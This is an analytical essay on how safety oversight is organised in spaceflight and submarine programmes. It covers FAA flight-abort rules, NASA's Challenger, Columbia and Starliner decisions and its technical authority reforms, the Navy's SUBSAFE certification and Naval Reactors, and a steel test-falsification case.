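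Part 450 also requires two safety posts inside the company. A mission director gives the final approval to proceed. A safety official independently monitors compliance and can examine every part of the operation, but takes concerns to the mission director. The director must ensure that these concerns are "addressed" but decides how, so the safety official has no veto. With an autonomous system, the company may run the entire launch. The separate authority over it is the FAA, which can refuse a licence or halt a licensed launch before flight.

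Some rockets no longer need a termination system. The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2021), a workshop slide deck, calls the new flight abort requirements "possibly the most innovative element" of the regulations. These requirements depend on the number of casualties expected if a particular failure happens, however unlikely that failure is. In the earlier example, this number is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05.

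| Expected casualties if the failure happens | What the operator needs |
| --- | --- |
| More than 0.01 | A highly reliable termination system |
| Between 0.001 and 0.01 | A termination system that meets a less demanding standard |
| 0.001 or less | No termination system for this purpose |

The rocket in the example would need the most reliable kind of system. Over land with half a person per square kilometre, the number would be 0.0005, and the operator could do without a system if the flight also met the ordinary casualty limits. An operator can ask the FAA to accept a rocket's demonstrated reliability instead. Leaving the probability of failure out of the main test is useful for a new rocket, because the operator's estimate of that probability is the least certain part of the calculation.

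### Complaints about cost and duplication

The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, studied range safety in 2000 partly because the Air Force wanted to spend less on it. The two ranges cost $731 million to run in 1998, excluding military pay, and their users paid back only $128 million. The $731 million covered everything on the ranges, including roads and buildings, so it is a poor measure of what safety cost. Rocket makers had more specific complaints.

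Lockheed Martin counted over 18,000 requirements in the safety rulebook and had to address 10,778 individually for its new Atlas V. It put the cost of certification at $1.8 million. A rocket that one range had approved still needed separate approval from the other. The older Atlas II was already flying from Florida when its certification for California began in 1993. By mid-1999, the process had cost over $1 million and was still unfinished. For a later version, the California range required $300,000 of tests on antennas whose design had flown from both coasts for nearly 30 years, and the antennas passed without any changes.

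The two sites differ, since a flight path that is safe from Florida may not be available from California. That justifies a second analysis of where debris would land, but hardly a second test of the same antenna. A second team may also catch what the first one missed, but the National Research Council gave no example of this among its cost figures, and the antenna tests found nothing.

A launch company's commercial interest in reliability gives it much less reason to pay for a good termination system. The companies could say that they have every reason to be careful because a failed launch drives away customers, but those customers leave because the rocket failed, whether it lands in the sea or on a town.

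Some useful precautions look expensive if they are judged only by the average number of casualties they prevent. If a casualty is valued at $10 million, removing all of the risk in the earlier example would be worth only $10,000 per launch. New certification standards added $60,000 to the cost of each Taurus, a smaller rocket. The argument for such spending is that it helps prevent the rare accident that kills many people at once, and the consequences that would follow. According to the council, one reason range safety developed as it did was the fear that a serious public accident would hold back important space programmes.

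The ranges have since addressed part of the complaint. Under the 2022 manual, a termination system needs joint approval for both ranges, and a rocket that one range has approved will generally get approval from the other after a shorter review. But some of the duplication is now between the ranges and the FAA. In its *Recommendation Report* (2026), the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, which the FAA set up with members from industry and government, asks the agency to accept the ranges' safety documents in their original form. The committee also wants the FAA to appoint a technical authority to settle disagreements between its staff and applicants, because companies could not tell who had the power to decide. Operators at Wallops already have such an authority, the Range Safety Chief Engineer.

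### Why operators accept the power

Operators can accept an officer who destroys their rockets because a rocket approaching a destruct line has almost always lost its chance of reaching orbit. An exception came in May 2017, when safety staff ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron from New Zealand even though the rocket was flying normally. The staff had lost its tracking data because a contractor had set up the ground equipment wrongly, and they followed the rule for missing data.

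The officer's job is also narrow. NASA generally excludes the rocket and its payload from the property that range safety protects, and the Air Force ranges were not responsible for whether a commercial mission succeeded. An officer who shared that responsibility would have to consider whether a malfunctioning rocket might recover. Instead, the officer watches a point move toward a line on a map, and both the officer and the company know in advance that the officer will stop the flight if the point is about to cross the line.

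The short time available also shields the officer from pressure, because nobody can call a meeting or telephone the officer's superiors in the few seconds before a rocket crosses a safety line. The company has to raise its objections while the rules are still under discussion, before anyone knows which rocket will go astray. The space shuttle was the hardest test of this arrangement, because its range safety officers had to be ready to destroy it with astronauts on board if it headed for a city.

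## Control over rules and exceptions: NASA before and after Columbia

The range safety officer could destroy a space shuttle to protect people on the ground, but nobody had comparable power to protect the astronauts. The shuttle programme controlled the technical requirements, decided when to waive them, and paid most of the safety staff who were meant to object. After NASA lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a new safety office at headquarters began signing the certificate that declared each shuttle ready to fly. NASA still lost Columbia in 2003, despite this apparent veto.

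A veto on launch day is weak if the operator controls the waivers. The official with the veto checks that the vehicle meets each requirement or has an approved waiver. Once managers have approved a waiver, the official would have to reopen their decision with the rocket on the pad. A House committee reached this conclusion after Challenger, in a passage that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces. The committee wrote that NASA's readiness reviews had worked as designed but could not be expected to stop a flight over "a design flaw that Project management had already determined an acceptable risk".

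### Challenger's seals

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of segments, with two rubber rings in each joint to keep the hot gas in. The second ring was supposed to hold if the first failed. In 1982 NASA accepted that the joint flexed at ignition and that the second ring might not seal, so it reclassified the joint as a part without a backup. Shuttle rules required a backup for any part whose failure would destroy the vehicle. In March 1983 managers waived this rule for the joint and kept flying the shuttle.

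The rings then began to come back scorched. After a launch in January 1985 that followed three exceptionally cold nights, engineers found that gas had eroded the first ring and reached the second. They wanted to test how the rubber behaved in the cold, but the work got low priority because such weather is rare in Florida. That July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a "launch constraint", which barred further flights until someone dealt with the problem. He then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

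The forecast for that launch was colder still. The evening before, 34 people in three places joined a conference call, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended waiting until it was at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Mulloy objected that this might mean waiting until April. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and a senior vice president told them to think like managers rather than engineers. They voted, without the engineers, to reverse the recommendation. A Marshall official asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke.

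No safety representative took part in the call, because nobody had thought to invite one. The officials who made the final launch decision never heard that Thiokol had at first advised against launching.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, called this "silent safety". It recommended a safety office with enough staff of its own, whose head would report to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office in July 1986 and abolished the post of chief engineer in the process. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the new safety chief did not get direct authority, and the safety offices at NASA's field centres still got their money from the programmes they checked.

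### Vaughan's two kinds of dependence

In *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control* (1990), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA's three safety bodies had missed the problem. Two of them, the safety and quality staff and a panel on crew safety, were inside NASA. The third was the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress set up after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967.

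The internal bodies had access to information but depended on NASA for their budgets, staff and standing. As money grew short and managers came to regard the shuttle as routine, NASA cut the safety staff and let the crew safety panel lapse. An employee who challenged a project manager was challenging the people who decided the size of the safety office.

The outside panel was freer to criticise, and in 1985 it told NASA to stop treating the shuttle as an operational vehicle. Its general diagnosis was right, but it had only nine members, who worked part-time and learned about the shuttle mainly from what NASA chose to show them, so they were never in a position to find the joint that would fail.

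So moving a safety body outside the agency frees it from the agency's budget but leaves it short of information, and moving it inside does the reverse. The conflict Woods later described, between knowing a project well and staying independent of it, is partly about loyalty, which is hard to regulate. Vaughan's version is easier to act on, because a legislature or an administrator could give an internal body its own budget or an outside body a legal right to the engineering records.

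In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organisation. It suggested that NASA fund all safety staff centrally, but NASA did not. In 1999 a review team found that the safety organisation was not independent enough and warned that managers were using past success to justify greater risk.

### Foam strikes become routine

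Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank, and pieces broke off during launch. The original requirements did not allow anything to hit the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. But the early strikes only damaged heat-resistant tiles, which technicians were replacing between flights anyway. Engineers and managers concluded that the design could tolerate the damage, and they took each safe landing as evidence that the next strike would be harmless too.

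Vaughan had described the same process with the booster rings in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called it the "normalization of deviance". People accept a small departure from the design, then use it as the baseline for judging a slightly larger one. The Columbia board adopted the idea and compared the engineers' accumulated experience to an elastic waistband.

In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the shuttle's boosters. Earlier foam losses from the same part of the tank had been formally classified as "in-flight anomalies", but managers gave this one a lower status. They set a deadline for action that fell after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's. A readiness review approved that next flight by restating old arguments. Once Columbia was in orbit, the chair of its mission management team looked up those arguments and called them "lousy" in an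 email.

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of foam struck the front edge of its left wing. Engineers at several centres saw the launch film the next day and wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. Staff at the Kennedy Space Center asked the department directly for the pictures, but programme managers cancelled the request and apologised for the breach of procedure. Managers told the team assessing the damage to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for pictures, without explaining how. The team could not do so because it needed the pictures to prove that the wing was damaged.

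The team resorted to a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. The Boeing engineers who ran it had recently taken over the task from a more experienced group, whom nobody consulted. Their first briefing took 40 minutes, but the mission management team received a three-minute version that left out the uncertainties. On February 1, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and the orbiter broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

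This time safety staff attended the meetings, but they listened and agreed because they had little basis for objecting. Each programme "bought" its safety support from the centres, so a programme with less money got less checking. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at different points in the process, and ran a pre-launch safety review that partly assessed the chief's own work. NASA's inspector general had criticised the post's overlapping duties in a March 2001 audit.

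Separate funding alone might not have saved Columbia. Engineers had helped to normalise both the foam strikes and the damaged O-rings, so an independent office that relied on the same analyses could have reached the same conclusion. NASA lacked a test of what foam could do to the wing. After the accident, the board had a block of foam fired at a wing panel, and the impact made a hole about 40 centimetres wide. A safety office with the money and authority to order that experiment could have done so before the launch.

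### Thousands of waivers

The board found that the shuttle's list of critical items contained 4,222 entries in the two most serious categories, where failure could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. Of these, 3,233 had waivers. More than 36% of the waivers, or about 1,160, had not been reviewed in ten years.

A waiver can be reasonable, since some parts, such as an aircraft's wings, have no practical backup. But granting waivers one at a time can hide their combined risk. If each waived part had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the shuttle on a given flight, each waiver would look harmless, but 3,233 of them would together produce a risk of about 1 in 300 per flight. No office in the shuttle programme was responsible for adding up such risks. Since 2001 the programme had not required Boeing, which did the orbiter's hazard analysis, to consider how failures in different parts of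 the shuttle might combine.

A 2002 task force on contracting out shuttle work had suggested giving an independent safety function one of three "keys" to each launch, and thus a launch-day veto. NASA and the main contractor would hold the other two. The board thought the idea imperfect, but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt preparations or intervene during a flight. Its own proposals extended to the earlier decisions that determine what a launch review covers.

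Recommendation 7.5-1 called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would set technical standards and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, so managers could not have downgraded the October 2002 foam strike on their own. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

Recommendation 7.5-2 would give the headquarters safety office "direct line authority" over the shuttle's safety staff, so they would take orders from it rather than from the programme, and would fund them independently. This would make it easier for safety staff to speak up. But they would still be checking the shuttle against requirements set by others, so the board also wanted engineers outside the programme to control them.

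| Responsibility | Before Columbia's loss | Under the board's proposals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical requirements and waivers | Shuttle programme | Technical authority |
| Deciding what is an anomaly | Shuttle programme | Technical authority |
| Hazard analysis of the whole shuttle | No single office | Technical authority |
| Command of shuttle safety staff | Divided among programme, centres and headquarters | Headquarters safety office |
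| Money for shuttle safety staff | Mostly the programme | Independent of the programme |
| Cost and schedule | Shuttle programme | Shuttle programme |

The proposals address both halves of Vaughan's analysis, since the authority would have had its own money and owned the hazard reports and failure analyses. The main evidence for them was that organisations the board admired, including the US Navy's submarine programmes, worked this way. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company that verifies launches for the Air Force. Rockets under its review failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets. The comparison is suggestive at best, because nobody had adjusted it for differences in the rockets and their histories.

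### The Independent Technical Authority

NASA could fly again before the new authority was in place. The board's recommendation 9.1-1 required only a detailed plan first, followed by annual progress reports to Congress. Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Committee on Science's hearing on the report that September (*The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*, 2003), was already worried that NASA was "trumpeting changes in its safety organization" that did not address the board's findings.

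The Diaz Team, an internal NASA group, then considered which of the findings applied beyond the shuttle. It concluded in *Organizational Structure* that safety and engineering organisations across the agency lacked authority and independence.

NASA established an Independent Technical Authority in late 2004 under the chief engineer, a post it had by then restored. The chief engineer delegated this authority to named senior engineers through written warrants. Some were responsible for a whole system, such as the shuttle, and others for a discipline, such as materials. A project manager who wanted a waiver had to get it from the warrant holder, whose pay did not come from the project.

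Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues analysed how this arrangement might fail in *Risk Analysis of NASA Independent Technical Authority* (2005). They mapped who was supposed to control whom, from Congress down to the contractors, and listed what each had to do to prevent unsafe decisions. They then looked for ways each control could fail. For instance, a warrant holder might approve an unsafe waiver, or might never receive the information needed to refuse it. They identified about 250 risks.

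The team also built a simulation, because a list of risks does not show how an organisation changes over the years. The simulation linked the new authority to launch rates, budgets, staffing, the ageing of the shuttle and the way NASA learned from incidents. These links formed feedback loops. A credible authority attracts good engineers, whose work makes it more credible. But after a long run of safe flights, managers come to believe that they have solved the safety problem and can spend the money elsewhere.

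The team ran the model 200 times with different assumptions about the authority. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority quickly gained influence and kept risk low for a long time. Its influence then slowly declined as success made the organisation complacent. In the remaining runs, the organisation rejected the authority early. Good engineers avoided working for it, its analyses got worse, project managers took less notice of them, and risk climbed to a high level and stayed there. Respected staff and visible support from senior leaders made the better outcome more likely.

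The number of outstanding waivers was a poor early warning. In the failing runs, it rose sharply only when risk was already climbing fast. The backlog of incidents under investigation responded sooner. The quality of the safety analyses and of the people doing them responded even earlier, but is harder to measure. The board's count of 3,233 waivers was therefore a good measure of how far the shuttle programme had drifted, but a manager who waited for such a number to rise would have acted too late.

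The model's percentages depend on its authors' assumptions and are not forecasts of what would happen at NASA. NASA also never gave the authority enough time to confirm or refute them.

### A looser arrangement

Within about a year of Michael Griffin becoming administrator in April 2005, NASA had replaced the warrants with a system that ran through the ordinary management of its field centres. NASA's programme management rules (NPR 7120.5) now divide technical authority into three branches: engineering, safety, and health and medicine. A project's chief engineer and safety officer report to their centre instead of to the project manager, and their funding does not pass through the project. Requests to waive a requirement go to the branch responsible for it.

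This arrangement keeps the board's central idea of separating control of requirements from the people with a schedule to meet. It is looser than the warrant system because authority is spread across many offices, and the centre directors above them also need programmes to bring work to their centres. One advantage is that an engineer in a centre's engineering department has colleagues, laboratories and a career there, whereas a warrant holder could end up as an isolated critic.

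The rules also let an employee who believes that a decision is seriously wrong dissent formally and ask higher management to review it. The two sides try to agree on a written statement of the facts and their positions, and they present it to the next level of both the programme and the technical authority. If the employee is still dissatisfied, the dispute can go up to the administrator.

Disputes between a project and its technical authority follow a similar path, except that the project manager may proceed "at risk" before the dispute is resolved, after informing the next level up. Under the rules, it is still preferable to resolve the dispute before anyone acts. Because the technical authority's refusal does not hold during the appeal, it falls short of a veto, at least for decisions that managers can make quickly and cannot reverse.

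The arrangement was seriously tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off parts of the tank. Griffin overruled them. He reasoned that a damaged shuttle's crew could shelter on the International Space Station, so the foam endangered the vehicle more than the people. Neither official appealed, and Discovery flew safely in July.

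One safe flight cannot show who was right, but NASA made this decision differently than it had in 1986. The objections were in writing, the person with the power to overrule them heard them directly, and he explained his reasons in public.

NASA also set up an independent source of technical analysis, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, at the Langley Research Center in Virginia. It announced the centre in July 2003, a month before the board reported. The centre has its own budget from headquarters and can draw specialists from across the agency to run tests and analyses that a programme has not asked for. An office like this could have ordered the foam experiment. The centre cannot stop a flight, however, so its findings affect a decision only if a manager or a technical authority acts on them.

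### Starliner

A harder case for the arrangement came in 2024, when two astronauts flew Boeing's Starliner capsule to the space station on its first crewed test. NASA had hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry its crews so that it would have a backup if one ran into trouble. It paid a fixed price for the service and supervised the design less closely than it had the shuttle's. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, later said that this "limited-touch" approach had left the agency without the knowledge to certify the spacecraft confidently.

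For Starliner, too, NASA had approved variances (its general term for departures from requirements) from the start, Isaacman (2026) told staff in *Message from Jared Isaacman*. Thrusters failed on both uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022, and tests before the first flight had suggested that they might overheat. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without settling the question.

On June 6, 2024, as Starliner approached the station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked. NASA and Boeing then spent much of the summer arguing over whether the astronauts should return in the spacecraft.

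NASA commissioned an investigation in February 2025 and published the results a year later. Investigators interviewed 66 people about how the organisation had worked, and The Space Review's *We failed them* describes their answers. Some participants felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof before Challenger's launch and during Columbia's flight. One interviewee said that opposing the favoured position was like "pushing a rock uphill". The programme was within six months of a planned launch for 41 months of a five-year period, so people were usually working against a deadline.

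Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes the report's finding that the technical authorities, the space station programme and the flight operations staff felt that the crew programme's leaders undervalued or ignored their input. It took "governance intervention" from above to ensure more analysis before the final decision. Roberto, a management scholar who had studied Columbia, saw the same organisational silence in both cases.

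The formal dissent process was of limited use during the argument. At a briefing in August 2024, officials said there had been no formal dissents because NASA had not yet made a decision that anyone could dissent from, The Space Review reported. The process therefore opens only after a decision, when managers may have spent weeks pushing for one answer. An official quoted by Roulette, a Reuters reporter, said the teams had no clear path for resolving conflict. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel blamed some of the confusion on NASA's failure to promptly declare a mishap, a declaration that would have made clear who was in charge of the decision.

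Even so, NASA made the cautious decision and sent Starliner home empty in September 2024. The astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March. During Starliner's descent, a thruster on the crew capsule failed, leaving no spare for one direction of control. The investigators concluded that if the remaining thruster for that direction had failed with astronauts aboard, the astronauts would have died.

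The comparison with Columbia probably makes the technical authorities look more effective than they were. Starliner's crew had a safe place to wait and another way home, so saying no to Boeing was much easier than admitting that Columbia might not be able to land. But the authorities' objections also helped Starliner's engineers get the extra tests they wanted, while Columbia's engineers did not get theirs. The authorities had less effect on the earlier decision to launch with the thruster problem unresolved, when the programme's wish for two working spacecraft favoured launching. In NASA's statement on the investigation, Isaacman acknowledged that this wish had influenced engineering and operational decisions. He also ruled out another crewed flight until engineers had found and corrected the causes and fully qualified the propulsion system.

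### Changes in 2026

In May 2026 NASA (2026) announced that its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, would also serve as chief engineer. Field centre directors continued to report to Kshatriya, while the mission directorates began reporting directly to Isaacman. The commercial crew programme moved into a new Human Spaceflight directorate, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026).

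On the organisation chart, this separates the engineers from the missions, with the two chains of command meeting only at the administrator. NASA presented it as a way to protect the autonomy of engineering decisions. The drawback is that the head of technical authority now also manages the centres, including their budgets and workloads, while the agency's stated aim is to deliver missions faster. The board had wanted technical authority to have no connection to cost or schedule. Whether the dual role weakens the chief engineer will depend on how Kshatriya handles a waiver request that mission managers badly want approved.

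The safety office also has a new head. NASA Watch's *Nathan Vassberg* (2026) reproduced the August memo that made Vassberg its permanent chief after eight months in an acting role. As chief safety officer of the commercial crew programme from 2014 to 2021, Vassberg gained valuable inside knowledge of how NASA came to supervise Starliner as it did, but must now oversee a programme whose early safety decisions Vassberg helped to make. NASA's *Nathan Vassberg*, an official biography from the acting period, describes the job as policy and oversight of safety work across the agency. The Columbia board objected to a similar arrangement in 2003, when the safety chief set policy and gave advice but did not command the people who carried it out.

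## Certification and audit: the US Navy's submarine programmes

The US Navy programmes that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board admired include the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. It certifies that a submarine's hull and pipes can keep the sea out and that the boat can surface if they fail. A new boat needs this certification before its first sea trials and must keep it for the rest of its life.

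### Thresher

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States. All 129 people aboard died, 17 of them civilians. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told the House science committee what the Navy thinks happened. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the testing did not delay the vessel. Fourteen percent were substandard, which would mean more than 400 on the whole boat if the other joints were like the sample.

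At least one joint probably burst and flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment they needed to stop the flooding, and salt spray caused short circuits that shut down the reactor. The crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with air, but moisture in the system froze and blocked the pipes.

The shipyard had therefore found strong evidence of a problem, but the boat went to sea anyway. The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive and created SUBSAFE less than two months later. Each boat then had to earn certification before it could operate without restrictions.

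### Three offices

SUBSAFE divides control among three offices at the Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains the Navy's ships.

| Office | What it controls | What it cannot do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programme manager | Cost, schedule and carrying out the work | Waive or adapt a safety requirement |
| Technical authority | The requirements and any departures from them | Run the programme |
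| Safety and quality office | Audits and the certification process | Change the technical requirements by itself |

The programme manager collects the evidence for a boat and presents it to a certifying official, with representatives of the other two offices present. According to Sullivan, who headed the technical authority, each participant can stop the process until a problem is resolved to their satisfaction. For a new boat, the certifying official is the executive in charge of buying submarines. The managers of new boats report to that executive, so final approval comes from their own chain of command, but only if the other two offices agree.

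A joint NASA and Navy team compared the two organisations' methods shortly before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. NASA (2002) reported that the Navy did not normally accept waivers of the main SUBSAFE requirements for new boats. Rare exceptions needed the agreement of both the technical authority and the safety office. The shuttle programme, by contrast, was flying with thousands of waivers.

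The offices were less separate than they appear in the table. The safety office reported up to the Chief of Naval Operations, while the executive for new submarines reported to an assistant secretary of the Navy. But in late 2002 one admiral, Phil Davis, was both the executive for new submarines and the head of the directorate that contained the safety office. By February 2003, different admirals held the two posts.

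The separation was even weaker for boats coming out of a major overhaul. Their programme managers, the safety office and the technical representative all worked in the same directorate, whose head was the certifying official. The main protection was that the requirements belonged to a different directorate.

### From weld record to sea trials

Certification begins with the contract, which includes the SUBSAFE requirements. Only Navy-approved organisations may do the work. Reference books for each class of submarine define a boundary that includes every part that matters for keeping water out or recovering from a flood.

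Inside that boundary, each job must produce what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as a weld form, a pressure test result or a record of where the metal came from. The worker signs to certify that the job met the requirements. Even a sound weld cannot be certified without a record, because nobody could later show that it met them. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine.

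A government office at each private shipyard watches the work every day, and the safety office in Washington does two kinds of audit. A functional audit checks whether an organisation's procedures and working habits can produce a certifiable boat. A certification audit examines one boat, usually four to six weeks before its crew first takes charge.

Auditors sample records and equipment across the boat, then choose a few critical components for a "vertical" audit, which traces each one back to its origins. They ask who installed a valve, who inspected it, whether those people had the right training, who tested the metal and where the results are. The shipyard must correct the more serious faults before the boat can move to the next stage.

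The crew then operates the boat at the pier for several days as if it were at sea. If the three offices and the certifying official agree, the boat leaves for sea trials, often with some of its designers and senior managers aboard. A second review after the trials determines whether it can operate without restrictions.

### Losing certification and getting it back

A repair can undo what the audits established, so a procedure called re-entry control applies when, for example, a mechanic removes a valve from a certified seawater system. The paperwork describes the job and the standard it must meet, and the people who authorise, perform and test the work all sign it. Someone independent of the job checks the records before that part of the boat counts as certified again.

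Certification also depends on regular inspections of the hull and critical equipment. If the crew or the shipyard misses an inspection, the Navy can forbid the boat to submerge unless headquarters approves a waiver. If a boat has a minor defect, the Navy can let it sail with a limit on its depth or speed until the defect is repaired.

After an overhaul of more than six months, the safety office audits the boat again. Headquarters certifies the shipyard's work, the fleet confirms that everything the shipyard did not work on is still in order, and the fleet's submarine commander restores the certification. For shorter overhauls, the shipyard's quality staff and the fleet do the audits.

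This system relies on workers admitting mistakes. Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine held about 140 formal reviews a year of mistakes in its non-nuclear work. Under an agreement with the union, managers could not use the results to punish anyone, but they could discipline a worker who hid a mistake.

### Naval Reactors

The same submarines have a second safety system that works on nearly the opposite principle, with one organisation responsible for both design and oversight. Naval Reactors, which Admiral Hyman Rickover founded in 1948, designs the Navy's nuclear power plants, sets their safety rules and oversees them until disposal. Its director holds senior posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy and serves for eight years, longer than most officers who might want a quick decision stay in their posts.

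In *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*, Bowman told the House science committee how the organisation worked in 2003, when he was its director. The headquarters had only about 380 people, and about 50 of them reported directly to the director. These included representatives at shipyards, laboratories and major suppliers, so a shipyard manager could not filter what they told headquarters. Every office with a stake in a decision had to record its agreement or dissent, and the director heard both sides of a dispute in person. Engineers first worked out which solutions were technically acceptable, and only then considered cost and schedule.

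Naval Reactors made safety everyone's job, and Bowman did not want a separate safety department that tried to "impose its oversight" on everyone else. But the organisation did have a small section for reactor safety analysis, partly to check independently that the staff were not getting used to threats to safety.

By mid-2003, according to NASA (2003), Naval Reactors had accumulated over 5,400 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. If the risk was constant, the true rate was probably no higher than about 1 accident per 1,800 reactor-years. At that upper limit, the 103 reactors Bowman was responsible for would still have an accident about every 17 years.

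Naval Reactors is independent of the shipbuilders and of the captains who want to sail, but not of the reactor's designers. If its director became careless, few people inside the organisation could do much about it. Safety therefore depends heavily on choosing and training the right people, which is harder to copy than an organisation's structure. The director personally interviewed every officer who joined. At a public meeting whose transcript the Department of Energy published, a speaker presenting the Naval Reactors record warned that its lessons might not transfer to organisations with different missions, cultures or leaders.

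### Sixteen losses before, one after

The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about 21 by 2026. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and the Navy has never lost a certified submarine.

Comparing the rates of submarine losses before and after SUBSAFE gives the programme too much credit. Sullivan said that Scorpion probably sank for reasons SUBSAFE would not have addressed, but the 16 earlier losses include every non-combat cause. A fair comparison would either count Scorpion or remove the earlier losses that had nothing to do with flooding or recovery. The boats also changed, from the small submarines of 1915 to nuclear ones, whose crews get far more training and whose designers could learn from every earlier class.

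If SUBSAFE could have prevented only a quarter of the earlier losses, the expected number of relevant losses since 1963 falls from 21 to about 5. If better boats and training would have prevented three-quarters of those anyway, the expected number falls to 1.3, and the Navy would have had about a 1-in-4 chance of losing none even if SUBSAFE had done nothing. Both fractions are invented, but they show how much of SUBSAFE's apparent effect depends on what else changed.

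The record also provides little evidence about the value of a separate safety office, because the Navy did not set up the present one until September 1985. Audits had existed since 1963, but when the new office and a group of senior engineers examined the programme in the mid-1980s, they found that people had become complacent and begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements. No certified boat sank while discipline was slack, so either the designs had generous margins or the Navy was lucky.

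Thresher itself is a stronger argument for SUBSAFE. Under the current rules, a shipyard that found that one joint in seven was bad would have to record the finding, and both the technical authority and the safety office could keep the boat in port.

### False test results at Bradken

A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, owned by Bradken from 2008, was the Navy's leading supplier of steel castings for submarine hulls. According to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), the foundry's director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified strength and toughness test results over 32 years. The false results covered more than 240 batches, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy, and affected 30 submarines.

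The judge who sentenced Thomas to 30 months in prison called her offence a crime of pride, committed by someone who thought "she knew better than those who set the standards". In effect, Thomas was secretly granting waivers, which only the technical authority may do under SUBSAFE.

The auditors had been asking for the right documents. NASA's 2002 description of a vertical audit, written while the fraud was going on, includes asking where the toughness results for a batch of metal are. But an auditor who asked that could be shown a false certificate and accept it. Several organisations checked the paperwork, and they could all have been relying on the same person's signature.

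The Department of Energy's *Falsified Test Results for Components that have Potential Safety Implications* (2022) concluded that routine inspections would probably have missed the bad steel. Some of the falsified results came from the Charpy test, which measures toughness by breaking a notched sample. Portsmouth tested critical materials on arrival, but its methods left them intact, so they could not repeat the Charpy test.

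An independent laboratory could have caught the fraud by testing its own samples. If half the batches were bad and a second test reliably exposed them, testing five random batches would have had a 3% chance of missing the problem. The auditors were managerially independent of the foundry, but for this steel they were not technically independent, because they did not produce their own data.

The fraud came to light in May 2017, when an employee in the foundry's laboratory noticed that someone had altered test cards. Bradken told the Navy, but then suggested that the discrepancies were not fraud. The company later admitted that this suggestion had hindered the investigation, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). Investigators established the scale of the fraud by comparing the foundry's internal records with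 the results Thomas had certified, as HeraldNet's *Feds* reported. An auditor with access to both could have made the same comparison years earlier.

The court documents did not allege that any part had failed. By 2022 the Navy had spent nearly $14 million, including the cost of 50,000 hours of engineering work, assessing the parts and the risk to the submarines. It will have to monitor some of them from now on.

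### What the arrangement depends on

SUBSAFE covers only preventing flooding and recovering from it. Other offices handle fire, weapons and the reactor, and the programme does not try to ensure that a submarine completes its mission. Because the scope is narrow, the Navy can define which parts are covered and write down what each must withstand. Auditors can then check records against those requirements, which is much easier than judging whether a whole submarine is safe.

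Writing requirements in advance also assumes that engineers know what can go wrong. The specification for each new class of submarine builds on earlier ones, so most of the rules are based on decades of experience. For new technology, the contractor proposes an approach and the Navy reviews it. Checks on new technology were also less independent. When computers took over steering and depth control on the Virginia class, Navy laboratories checked the critical software, but they worked within the project team and did not report to a higher level of management.

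Auditing also takes experienced engineers. By 1998 the Naval Sea Systems Command was losing about 750 engineers a year. It hired 1,000 over the next few years, for a net gain of 300, but in 2003 Sullivan still worried that further cuts would leave too few people to oversee construction and maintenance.

The Navy can refuse a submarine because the shipyard cannot sell an uncertified nuclear submarine to anyone else. NASA's team summed up the safety office's protection from budget pressure as "no certification, no submarine". The Navy also bears most of the harm if a boat sinks, so it has far more reason to refuse a dangerous one than a customer who could pass the loss on to others.

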